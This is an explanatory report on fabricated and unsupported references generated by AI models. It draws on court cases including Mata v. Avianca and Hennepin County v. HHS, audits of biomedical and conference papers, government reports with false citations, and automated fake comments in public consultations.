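Which rate matters to a writer depends on what they do after a refusal. The 10.2% rate applies to someone who deletes the unsupported sentence or looks for a source in a library. The 21.3% rate applies to someone who needs 30 references and keeps asking about other points until they have them, and about six of those references will be invented. Neither writer can know what to expect from a fabrication rate reported without the refusal rate.

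### Real sources that do not support the claim

A reference can pass every test described so far and still not support the claim it is cited for. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at PwC (2026) looked for this problem in reports that 14 models wrote as deep-research agents. They extracted each claim with its link, fetched the page, and had an AI judge decide whether the page supported the claim.

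For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject. But the page supported the claim in only 39% of cases for GPT-5 Mini, the worst of the 11, and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best. A committee clerk who clicked on one of these links would usually find a real page on the right topic, and might easily assume the claim was confirmed.

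More searching seemed to make the citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the number of times a model could use its tools from two to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links still worked and the pages were still relevant. They suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine material from too many pages.

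The method probably exaggerates the problem. The judge marked claims as unsupported when it was unsure about them, not only when the page contradicted or didn't mention them. The software also applied a link at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in the passage that had no link of its own, including any the link wasn't meant to support. If heavier searching led to longer passages between links, this way of applying links could explain some of the decline.

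Amani and colleagues checked each claim against every page the model had retrieved, including pages it did not cite. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any of those pages. These claims also tended to be less accurate. In the ChatGPT conversations, they averaged 2.84 out of five for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. Here too, an AI model made the judgments.

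### A submission with 30 references

Finished documents usually contain fewer inventions than raw model output, because people remove some of them. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in only about 1% of the conference papers they audited. But even a low rate adds up over a long reference list. Suppose that 2% of the references in submissions to an inquiry remain fabricated after whatever checking the authors do. Each reference then has a 98% chance of being real. If errors are independent, so that one false reference makes another no more likely, the chance that all 30 references in a submission are real is

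0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

and the chance that at least one is fabricated is about 45%. At the 7.1% that Bernstein and colleagues measured, it would be 89%.

However, errors within one submission are probably not independent, because the references usually come from the same model and concern the same subject, and the same person either checks them or doesn't. Errors clustered strongly in Bernstein and colleagues' results. A typical response had eight references, and 49% of all references were correct in every detail. If errors were independent, only about one response of that length in 300 would have been entirely correct, but 8% of all responses were, or about one in 12. Fabrications also clustered. Most responses had none, but at least one had seven. Topaz and colleagues mention a published surgery paper in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated, which independent errors at a rate of 2% would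 essentially never produce.

If fabrications are concentrated in some submissions, a given submission is less likely to contain one. When the fabrication rate *p* varies between submissions, the chance of a clean submission is the average of (1 − *p*)³⁰, which is never smaller than the value at the average *p*. So at an overall rate of 2%, the chance that a submission contains a fabrication is at most 45%. In an extreme case, 95% of authors might check everything while the other 5% send in lists that are 40% fabricated. The overall rate would still be 2%, but only 5% of submissions would contain any fabrications, with about 12 in each.

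Those submissions would be fairly easy to catch. If 12 of the 30 references in a list were fabricated, a clerk who looked up five at random would find at least one fabrication 94% of the time. If only one were fabricated, the clerk would miss it five times out of six.

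## How many invented references reach courts and research journals?

By late November 2026 Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had found 2,334 court cases in which someone relied on material an AI system had made up. His count covers cases in which judges noticed the fabrication. Among biomedical papers published in the first weeks of 2026, about one in 277 had at least one fabricated reference, according to a software check of millions of papers.

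### Mata v. Avianca

The first case to become famous was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against the airline Avianca in a federal court in New York. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT to find precedents for opposing a motion to dismiss because, they explained, their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist, according to Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the decisions, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and filed what they presented as copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those opinions too, and the opinions cited more cases that did not exist.

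In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on a false opinion. Failing to check the brief was negligent, but Castel found that the lawyers had also acted in bad faith, and stressed that they had avoided the truth and misled the court after the challenge.

Castel also attached one of the invented opinions, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", to the ruling as a warning, watermarked with an instruction not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, copied the opinion's full text into their collections and added links to the cases it cited. They replaced the text with an image a few days later, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). By June 2026 only one other court had cited "Varghese", and it did so to illustrate the danger.

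### Charlotin's database

Charlotin started the database in April 2025 after noticing how little data there was on the problem. It includes a case only if a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on AI-invented material, although Charlotin makes some exceptions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Most entries involve fabricated case law, but the database also covers invented quotations and misstatements of real cases.

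Charlotin's database listed 116 cases on 25 May 2025, when *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025) drew attention to it. A year later it had 1,455, and by 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to the legal software company Vaquill AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), a profile of Charlotin, gives the figure of 2,334.

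Quarterly figures are more informative than a running total, which can only go up. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools.

Some of the decline is probably due to delay in finding cases. If 117 of the 2,334 cases date from October or later, the other 2,217 are older, but the database held only 2,184 cases on 10 October. Charlotin must therefore have added some 30 older cases in about six weeks, so the counts for recent quarters will probably keep growing.

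The errors may also be getting harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which said in February that the errors are now often false quotations or false statements of law. A search for the case name will not expose these, because the case is real.

### Who files them, and what happens next

Most of the people in the database represent themselves. UNC Law Library reports that in June 2026 these litigants accounted for about 60% of the American cases and lawyers for about 40%. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributed 64% of the entries in a separate British collection to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers or their firms. The rest were mixed or unclear.

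Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025. About 90% of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers, though two had more than 1,000. Small practices dominate the American profession, as Pfefferkorn notes, so they would make up much of the list even if every firm made mistakes at the same rate. The figures can't show that small firms and unrepresented people are more careless, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepares with AI. Lee gives a similar warning about the British percentages.

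Expert witnesses have also filed false references, as in *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to Minnesota's law on political deepfakes. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, an expert used Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which gave a real article the wrong title and authors. The judge struck part of the filing and considered the error when assessing the expert's credibility.

Penalties vary widely. Judges often only warn people who represent themselves. Among the 2025 cases that Charlotin describes, a court in Hawaii fined a lawyer only $100 for one fabricated case, partly because the lawyer had been candid about it. A Utah court made a firm refund its client, pay the other side's costs for dealing with the petition and give $1,000 to charity. In Mississippi, a judge dismissed part of an unrepresented woman's lawsuit, partly to punish her for the invented cases in it. A $110,000 fine against a lawyer in Oregon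 was thought to be the highest yet, according to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026).

Courts tend to punish lying about the error more harshly than the error itself. In November 2026, Ohio's supreme court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer for dishonesty about four invented cases and for other violations, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). The Hawaiian and Utah lawyers had quickly admitted their errors.

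### What the count leaves out

Charlotin's database counts the cases that have been found, but it doesn't show how common they are among all filings. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, gives a rough estimate of one in 41,000 cases. It divides the about 40 million American cases filed since January 2023 by the 955 or so that Charlotin had documented at the time.

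That ratio is a poor guide to the risk in any particular brief. Its denominator is far too large because many lawsuits settle or end by default before anyone writes a legal argument, and some of the rest involve no AI. Its numerator is too small because it includes only errors that somebody caught and a court then wrote about, a limit that Clio and UNC Law Library both point out. Measuring the actual rate would require checking every citation in a random sample of filings.

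UNC Law Library reported three counts, from early June 2026, of American cases involving invented references. They give some idea of how many cases a count can miss even after a judge has noticed the problem. Lexis and Westlaw attach warnings to rulings that discuss suspected invented references, so those warnings can also be counted.

| Source | Federal cases | State cases |
|---|---|---|
| Charlotin's database | about 720 | about 340 |
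| Lexis warnings | 673 | 216 |
| Westlaw warnings | 645 | 152 |

The three databases have similar federal counts, which suggests that each includes most federal rulings on the subject. Their state counts differ by more than a factor of two. State courts hear the great majority of American lawsuits, so they are unlikely to have fewer of these incidents than federal courts. Many state rulings are probably in none of the databases. Charlotin says that coverage is better for the United States than elsewhere because its court records are easier to get, so foreign cases must be missing too.

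Charlotin says, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." This is a reasonable comment on the number of known cases relative to the enormous volume of litigation, but a judge can't use it to decide how far to trust a brief written with a chatbot.

### State v. Smith

A false citation also does not prove that a language model was involved. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which the defendant's brief cited two cases that do not exist. The lawyer admitted this and said she had checked too little, but could not explain where the cases had come from. She told the court that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of the brief. The court removed the citations and the arguments attached to them and referred her to its disciplinary counsel, but did not decide where the cases had come from.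 In its view, lawyers have to verify their citations whether or not they use AI.

Axis Intelligence, which runs a different tracker from Charlotin's, nevertheless listed the case as a documented AI failure. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that this broke the tracker's own rule, which excludes judgments that do not establish where a false citation came from.

The lawyer's denial doesn't settle whether AI was used, either. Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* reports that in an earlier Nebraska case, a divorce lawyer repeatedly denied using AI for a brief in which the justices listed 20 examples of false quotations, wrong case numbers and misreported rulings. The lawyer later admitted in an affidavit that an AI tool had drafted the brief, according to the legal site Divorce.law.

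People can also deny in good faith that AI was used and be wrong. In the Utah case, a law clerk had put the ChatGPT citation into the petition without the lawyers' knowledge. In a British case, *Bandla v. Solicitors Regulation Authority*, a former solicitor cited at least 27 cases that the regulator could not find, and blamed Google searches. The court found his explanations unreliable. But Google now puts AI-written summaries above many results, so a person could pick up an invented case there without opening a chatbot.

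Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases named the AI tool. Many of Charlotin's entries mark the use of AI as "implied", meaning that someone inferred it from the filing. The inference is usually sound, because people rarely invent a whole case, with a judge and docket number, by accident. Still, some of the 2,334 cases may be the result of human error or fraud rather than AI.

### An audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers

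For journals there is something closer to a real rate. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to the medical journal *The Lancet*, describe an audit of 2,471,758 papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. (Topaz also led the test of 26 models on biomedical references.) The papers came from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, and contained 125.6 million references. The audit worked like this:

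1. Software kept the references that carried a PubMed identifier, a number unique to each article. This left 97.1 million, or 77%.
2. It looked up the article with that number and compared it with the reference. If the two did not match, it flagged the reference.
3. Filters removed formatting problems, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, removed references that looked like careless versions of a real title.
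4. The software searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Google Scholar and two other large indexes. If a title was in none of them, it counted the reference as fabricated. If the title did exist, it recorded a wrong identifier instead.

It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. According to the trade magazine NZ Optics, the steepest rise began in mid-2024, when AI writing tools were spreading.

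Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries without seeing how the software had classified them, and estimated its precision at 91%. So around 360 of the 4,046 flagged entries may be false alarms. If false alarms occur at a steady rate, they make up a larger share of the small 2023 total than of later totals, and the real increase is steeper than the audit shows.

The validation did not measure how many fabrications the audit missed, which is a bigger uncertainty. An invented article has no PubMed identifier of its own, so the audit could catch one only if the reference carried an identifier anyway, normally one belonging to another article. Invented references without an identifier went into the 23% that the researchers set aside and describe as mostly websites, books and reports. The true rate could therefore be several times higher than one in 277, though nobody can say how much higher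 from these data. NZ Optics mentions an analysis in *Nature* suggesting that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 may contain invalid AI-generated references, which would be far more than the *Lancet* audit found in its sample.

The evidence that invented references are increasing is stronger than the estimate of how common they are. The trend would be misleading only if invented references had become much more likely to carry an identifier over the three years. Topaz and colleagues list careless use of AI, paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) and deliberate misconduct as possible causes. The timing suggests AI as a cause, but the audit did not trace any reference to a chatbot.

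### Conference papers and NeurIPS

Computer science conferences publish much of the kind of research that appears in journals in other fields. Xu and colleagues audited 56,381 papers that eight leading conferences on AI and computer security published between 2020 and 2025. The software from their model tests flagged 2,530 of the 2.2 million references, and sixteen research assistants then spent about a month looking for these by hand. More than half were genuine, and another 490 were websites or similar sources. That left 739 invalid references in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the papers audited. Of the invalid references, 136 referred to real works with seriously wrong details, and the team could find no trace of the other 603.

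The highest number was at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, where 308 of 20,387 papers (1.5%) had at least one invalid reference. One paper accepted in 2025 cited "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, in the *Journal of Software Engineering*. Xu and colleagues found no such article and consider it a clear fabrication, with generic names and a plausible title. GPTZero, which makes a detector for AI-generated text, has separately reported invented references in papers accepted for the same conference. Awareness evidently offers little protection, since NeurIPS authors know as well as anyone that language models invent references.

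This audit also undercounts because it compared only titles. A real title with invented authors would pass, and wrong authors are the most common error in references that models write. Xu and colleagues examined 400 references that their software had accepted and found that all were valid. But a sample of 400 with no errors is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.75%, which would be more than 16,000 of the 2.2 million references.

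### Errors older than ChatGPT

False references appeared in print long before language models existed. Early studies of citations, which Xu and colleagues summarise, found wrong names, years and page numbers, and sometimes sources that did not exist. One earlier study estimated that researchers copy a substantial share of citations from other papers' reference lists without ever opening the original.

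Copying of this kind, rather than invention, explains the most common error found in the conference audit. Sixteen papers cite an article on a technique called AugMix under a wrong title, and Google Scholar shows 220 citations of that version. The error may have started at OpenReview, a site where conferences handle submissions, whose "cite" button returned the wrong title.

Some pre-AI references are harder to explain. A 2022 security paper cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as part of the proceedings of a 2021 conference. Xu and colleagues searched the complete proceedings and did not find it. The conference took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so ChatGPT can't have produced the reference. They suspect that some untraceable references point to internal or restricted documents.

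The two audits lead to very different estimates of how much of today's problem is old. At the computer-science conferences, the share of papers with an invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then jumped to 1.61% in 2025. If the earlier average of 0.89% is the human background rate, it accounts for more than half of the 2025 figure. About 235 papers had invalid references that year, roughly 105 more than that background rate would produce.

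The *Lancet* audit doesn't cover any year before ChatGPT's release. But most papers published in early 2023 were written before the release, so the 2023 rate is probably a fair upper limit for the rate before ChatGPT. The 2023 rate is about a tenth of the rate in early 2026, which suggests that at least nine-tenths of the current problem in biomedicine is new.

Most of the gap probably comes from what each audit counted. Topaz and colleagues tried to remove garbled versions of real titles, the typical human mistake, and so started from a very low base. Xu and colleagues kept the worst of these. A count of all reference errors will show a modest recent rise on top of many long-standing errors, while a count of works that don't exist will show a much steeper rise. The second count better measures what language models have added.

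The conference figures did not change in 2023 or 2024, which is odd because chatbots were already popular and much worse at references. Xu and colleagues suggest that the later change came with AI agents that draft whole sections of a paper, including the bibliography, with little supervision, but they say their data do not establish a cause.

### An opponent in court, usually nobody at a journal

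In *Mata*, the airline's lawyers looked for the cited cases and could not find them. In the Utah case, the other side also showed the court that a cited case existed only in ChatGPT's output. Judges catch some errors themselves. An Israeli judge came across a quotation, attributed to one of her own judgments, that she had never written, and the judge in the Mississippi case became suspicious because the invented cases fitted the argument much better than the real ones. This checking is probably weakest when neither side has a lawyer, since neither may know how to look up a case. Some courts have added duties of their own. Florida's, for example, began requiring filers in May 2026 to verify that their authorities exist.

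A journal article has no opposing party to check its references. The author wants it published, and the reviewers are unpaid volunteers who mainly judge the methods and results. Xu and colleagues collected 94 usable survey responses from researchers. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 77% said they do not check references thoroughly and 80% had never suspected a fake one. Among authors, 41% said they paste in reference entries without checking them. The sample is small, and normal practice may be worse, since people who answer a survey about citations may care more about them than most.

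Journal editors do not always catch false references. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* describes an editorial signed by the editors of a higher-education journal in which at least nine of the 31 references did not exist or had the wrong journal or authors.

In the survey, 91% of respondents thought authors are responsible for accurate citations. When they come across a suspicious reference, 44% said they ignore it or look into it privately, which leaves it in place for the next reader.

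## What invented evidence has reached lawmakers and government documents?

Parliamentary inquiries, like journals, accept documents from people who want something, and usually nobody involved has a reason to check the sources they cite. In Australia, journalists have started checking them.

On 1 September 2026 the Guardian published an analysis of research documents that Australian parliamentary committees had received. At least 39 of them summarised scientific work incorrectly or cited references that do not exist, according to Pieuvre. An invented reference suggests that a language model was used, but advocates were misreading real studies long before chatbots, so some of the 39 may have nothing to do with AI. The figure is also a minimum, and it can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many documents the journalists checked. A single inquiry can receive hundreds. The Senate's inquiry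 into climate and energy misinformation drew 247 written submissions, according to the ANU Institute for Climate, Energy and Disaster Solutions, and some of them contained fake content generated by AI.

A false reference does more damage if the committee repeats it in its report. Few people read submissions, but ministers, journalists and members of later inquiries read committee reports, and they reasonably assume that somebody has checked the evidence. Someone who then cites the report has no reason to look for the original study.

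### A request for A$20 million

The OurFutures Institute, based at the University of Sydney, wanted A$20 million from the government for a programme to prevent gambling problems among people aged 15 to 20. To support its budget submission, it sent a review of the evidence on youth gambling to at least ten politicians and officials. The Guardian's *Concerns ‘AI slop’ used by University of Sydney-based institute to lobby* (2026) reported at least 21 faulty references in the review, some with broken links. Senator David Pocock, one of the recipients, said the review appeared to be "slop written by AI".

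The institute's director blamed a reference "editing tool" and said the review's claims were sound and based on evidence. Both statements could be true. Young people do gamble, researchers have studied it, and a broken link may once have led to a real paper. But a politician who receives the review can't tell a sound claim with a damaged reference from an unsupported one, and has to take the institute's word. The institute was also asking for money based on its expertise, which includes citing sources accurately.

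Unlike the Bard submissions of 2023, the review contained no accusations that a company might have disputed, so its errors could easily have gone unnoticed if a newspaper had not checked the references.

### Reports that governments issued or paid for

Governments have also published false references. Outsiders found the errors in the five reports below after publication. Journalists found them in the American, Newfoundland and social media cases, a university researcher found them in Deloitte's Australian report, and academics in Germany found them in the report from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

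| Report | Faulty references | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| US "Make Our Children Healthy Again" report | Several nonexistent studies, and at least 21 dead links among 522 footnotes | Inferred |
| Deloitte for Australia's employment department | 14 of 141 sources missing from the corrected version, and an invented quotation | Admitted, for a different task |
| Deloitte for Newfoundland and Labrador | At least four false citations | Admitted, for some citations |
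| ENISA threat report | 26 of 492 footnotes | Admitted, for minor editing |
| Age-checking trial for Australia's social media ban | Links to nonexistent articles in one section | Admitted for editing, denied as the cause |

In May 2025, a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found seven cited studies that did not appear to exist, and an epidemiologist named as an author of one said she had not written it. The Washington Post then checked all 522 footnotes and found 21 dead links, a figure that HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* (2026) repeats. A dead link doesn't prove that a source was invented, because genuine web pages also move or disappear. The White House described the errors as formatting problems and issued a corrected version, without saying whether anyone had used AI. The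 Post also found that some web addresses contained a marker that OpenAI's software adds to citations. This is good evidence that someone used ChatGPT for at least some of the references, though it doesn't show who wrote the rest of the report.

Deloitte reviewed the computer system that the Australian government uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, became suspicious of the report when he saw that it credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford with a book he had never heard of. *Deloitte will refund Australian government for AI hallucination-filled report* compares the original report with the revised version. Deloitte removed fake publications attributed to Crawford and other academics, along with an invented quotation from a federal court ruling, which it had attributed to a judge whose name it misspelled. The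 quotation was arguably the worst error, because the government needed to know whether its penalties were lawful.

In the corrected report, Deloitte also disclosed that it had used GPT-4o to help compare the system's code with its requirements. This doesn't readily explain the false references, because comparing code with requirements doesn't involve citing law professors. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

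**Deloitte's Canadian report.** Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a plan to staff its health service. In November 2025, The Independent, a news site in the province, reported that the plan contained false citations. One credited a nursing professor with a paper that does not exist and listed co-authors, some of whom she had never worked with. Deloitte's Canadian firm stood by the recommendations. It said that AI had not written the report but had been used to support a small number of the research citations. This is the most direct admission among the five because it concerns the citations, the part of the report that was wrong.

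ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes reports on who is attacking European computer systems and how. Academics at the Westphalian University of Applied Sciences checked the footnotes and found that about 5% of those in one report were faulty, according to Der Spiegel. A spot check of five random footnotes from that report would have had about a 76% chance of finding no errors. ENISA acknowledged the errors and said it had used AI for minor editing.

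Australia bars children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British organisation, ran an A$3.48 million trial of technology for checking users' ages. The Guardian's *Report supporting Australia’s teen social media ban appears to contain AI hallucinations* found that one section of the trial's report linked to academic articles that do not exist. The report's writers admitted using ChatGPT for editing but denied that AI had invented the references.

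OurFutures, ENISA and the trial's organisers all said either that editing explained the errors or that they had used AI only for editing. That sounds like a milder fault than asking a chatbot for sources, but AI could still be the cause, because a language model that tidies a reference list normally rewrites it and can alter correct details. If an editing tool damaged a genuine reference, the organisation should be able to produce the original article from its notes or an earlier draft. If it can't, the reference was probably never real.

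### Hennepin County v. HHS

The American case with the fullest public record concerns grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Since 2010, Congress has funded local programmes through the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program, run by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), Congress provided $101 million for 2026, and three-quarters of the grant money, known as Tier 1, must go to repeating programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". The remaining quarter, Tier 2, pays for developing and testing new ideas, which can later qualify for Tier 1 if they succeed.

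The programme is unusual because Congress had written a standard of evidence into the law, and HHS could not waive it. A new government can often redirect other spending simply because its priorities have changed.

On 23 June 2026 HHS invited grant applications under new conditions. Grantees in both tiers had to teach abstinence and "body literacy", which HHS described as knowing how a healthy body works, and align their work with the department's priorities on gender and diversity. They could not "normalize" sexual activity among minors. The Tier 1 notice also left out HHS's evidence review, a process similar to peer review that the department had used to decide which programmes were good enough to repeat.

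Three days later HHS told nearly all its existing grantees that it was ending their funding. The news service Stateline reported that the department was cancelling 53 of 67 grants, worth about $68 million, two years before they were due to expire.

Two counties, Hennepin in Minnesota and King in Washington State, sued in July along with a Planned Parenthood affiliate and SIECUS, a sex education organisation. Kate Talmor, one of their lawyers, looked up the seven articles that HHS had cited in the two notices. She could not find five of them as cited. *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), by the fact-checking site Crosscheck, lists them, and the plaintiffs' brief, which Public Citizen (2026) published, explains what was wrong:

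- Two articles appeared to be entirely invented.
- Three had real authors, but the journals HHS named had not published them. Their titles resembled articles that the same authors had published in other journals.
- The real articles behind two of those three did not support HHS's claims either. HHS cited one on "adolescent sexual decision-making", but the researchers had studied sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners. It cited the other to show that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent, but that article reviewed how well various fertility-tracking methods work for family planning.

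The plaintiffs did not challenge the other two citations.

Nobody at HHS has publicly explained the errors, and the department did not answer the Washington Post's questions, according to HealthDay. The plaintiffs argued that it was reasonable to infer that AI was used. Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that such references are "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but he did not find that HHS had used AI. The inference is strong. A careless person may copy the wrong year or page number, but is much less likely to attach a real author to a slightly wrong title and an entirely wrong journal three times in a list of seven, as language models often do. Confirming it would still take a draft, a chat history or a witness.

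### What the judge decided

On 19 August the judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects the plaintiffs while their case continues. Cooper (2026), in *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, barred HHS from carrying out its new policy until a final ruling. The plaintiffs had to show, among other things, that they were likely to win. The judge thought that they probably would, because the policy was likely "arbitrary and capricious". Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency must act reasonably and explain its reasons, and a court can set aside a decision that runs counter to the evidence the agency had. The judge gave three main groups of reasons:

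- *Vagueness.* HHS had not defined terms such as "normalize", so grantees could not tell what it allowed. Hennepin County was left to guess why its curriculum had cost it the grant.
- *Weak or missing evidence.* HHS required abstinence teaching everywhere, although the evidence before the court suggested that teaching abstinence alone generally doesn't reduce pregnancies. It also ignored evidence against its warnings about birth control, and did not explain why every grantee should teach body literacy.
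- *An unexplained change.* HHS had dropped its evidence review, shortened the grants from five years to two and given an advantage to applicants with no experience of the programme, without properly acknowledging that it was changing its position.

In a 61-page opinion, the false references came up under the second heading, in one sentence and a supporting quotation from Talmor's declaration.

The judge did not restore the cancelled grants. The law sends certain disputes over government contracts to a different court, the Court of Federal Claims, and he was unsure whether these grants counted as contracts. HealthDay's headline that the grants were "spared for now" is therefore wrong about the 53 that HHS had cancelled. The injunction stopped HHS from giving out money under the new conditions, which left the old grantees a chance to compete for it later. In September the plaintiffs asked the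 court to hold the programme's funds, and both sides had filed their arguments by the 16th, according to Georgetown Law's case tracker.

### Did the false references affect the ruling?

The invented citations probably made little difference. Congress required programmes that had been tested and could be repeated, but HHS had cited research about young people's bodies and behaviour. Even seven genuine articles of that kind would not have satisfied the Tier 1 rule. According to evidence that the government did not contest, no existing curriculum centred on body literacy and also met the other conditions, so no such programme could have been proven effective. HHS itself had written of a "near absence" of body literacy standards nationwide.

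The other faults would very likely have been enough on their own. The abstinence requirement, for instance, was also flawed because Congress had set aside another $35 million specifically for abstinence education. The judge compared this to giving $100 million to college sports and $35 million to college bobsledding, only for an official to spend the whole $100 million on bobsleds.

HHS had issued an earlier notice in July 2025 with several of the same restrictions. In October, another judge in the same court, Beryl Howell, struck it down, objecting to its vagueness and lack of any reasoned explanation. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, false references played no part in that decision. Since HHS lost both times, it is hard to argue that the invented studies decided the second case.

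The false studies may still have weakened HHS's position. Judges usually defer to an agency when scientific evidence is mixed. Under Tier 2, which exists to try out new ideas, HHS needed only a reasonable explanation for making everyone teach body literacy, not proof that it worked. A few real, relevant studies might have provided that explanation. The false ones gave the judge another reason to doubt that HHS had considered the evidence at all, though this is speculation about one judge's reasoning, and the government's lawyers barely defended the policy on its merits anyway.

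Crosscheck makes a stronger claim, that the false references appeared exactly where the law required evidence that HHS did not have. This suggests that someone needed studies and had a machine supply them, which may be what happened. But HHS also gave references in the Tier 2 notice, where the law did not require proof, so we can infer little about motive from where the references appear. A writer who asked a chatbot for background on body literacy, without considering the statute, could have produced the same footnotes.

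The invented studies also do not seem to have produced the policy. The government's lawyer told the court that the department had changed direction because of the incoming administration, and HHS had announced much of the policy a year earlier. In the letters cancelling grants, HHS cited its priorities and claimed that some curricula normalised sexual activity among adolescents. The grantees would almost certainly have been in the same position if the footnotes had been correct.

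### When did a decision change?

In the clearest case, Tasmania's parole board justified a media ban partly with invented case law. Susan Neill-Fraser, who was convicted in 2010 of murdering her partner, left prison on parole in 2022 and has always said she is innocent. In December 2024 and May 2025 the board imposed conditions that stopped her from saying so through the media, social media, podcasts or other people. A breach could have sent her back to prison for years.

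SmarterArticles' *Fake Case Law, Real Gag* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the state conceded that the board had relied on a document citing legal authorities that did not exist and were probably invented by AI, and that the court declared the conditions invalid. A public body had therefore restricted someone's speech for well over a year partly on the basis of invented law. The case doesn't prove that the board would have decided differently without the document, since it may have wanted the restriction first and looked for precedents afterwards. But a cautious board can use precedents to confirm that it has the power to act, so they could plausibly have mattered more here than the footnotes did at HHS.

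As far as the public record shows, the other cases had effects that were smaller or harder to trace. Deloitte lost part of a fee in Australia, but the department kept the recommendations. The White House corrected the children's health report without abandoning its agenda. The Australian parliament passed the social media ban in November 2024, before the trial's final report appeared in 2025, so false references in that report could have influenced how the government enforced the ban but not whether parliament adopted it.

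To show that one of the 39 inquiry documents changed a decision, someone would have to trace a false reference from the submission to a committee's recommendation, and then to a law or budget. They would also need reason to think the members would otherwise have chosen differently. Legislators rarely record which sources persuaded them, so a false reference could change a vote without leaving a record. The parole board and HHS put their reasons in writing, and people they harmed could challenge those reasons in court. That may be why the best evidence comes from their cases, even if invented evidence has had as much influence elsewhere.

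## How do automated campaigns distort public consultations?

A campaign can mislead a government without citing any source. When 20,000 people write to object to a rule, the number is evidence of how many people care and which side they are on. Suppose a town considering a leaf-blower ban receives 400 emails in favour, and one resident with a simple program sent 380 of them. Even if every claim about noise in those emails is true, the council now has a false picture of what its residents think.

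### What a comment count is worth

In US federal rule-making, the number of comments has almost no legal weight. An agency has the same duty to consider a relevant point whether one person or a million people make it, so a single comment with good data can matter more than a million form letters.

Elected politicians are freer to consider numbers, and have good reason to, because the people writing may also vote. In Washington State, anyone can go online before a committee hearing and sign in "pro" or "con" on a bill. KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed 'millionaire's tax' look unpopular* (2026) explains that the totals usually show how well interest groups can organise their members and are a poor guide to public opinion, though some lawmakers cite them. The effect of these totals on votes is unclear. A property tax bill in 2025 drew over 45,000 sign-ins,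 almost all against, and never got out of committee. In February 2026, about 61,000 people signed in against a tax on incomes above $1 million and about 19,000 for it, but the state senate passed it.

People choose whether to respond to a consultation, so even an honest count of responses is a weak measure of public opinion. Fake responses make it worse, and they do the most harm where officials were already treating the count as an opinion poll.

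### Net neutrality and Idaho

The best-known case is still the 2017 consultation on net neutrality. It drew about 22 million comments, and the New York attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. The industry-funded campaign for repeal submitted about 8.5 million of them, many in the names of real people without their consent. Another 9.3 million supported net neutrality under invented names, and a 19-year-old student generated 7.7 million of those with automated software.

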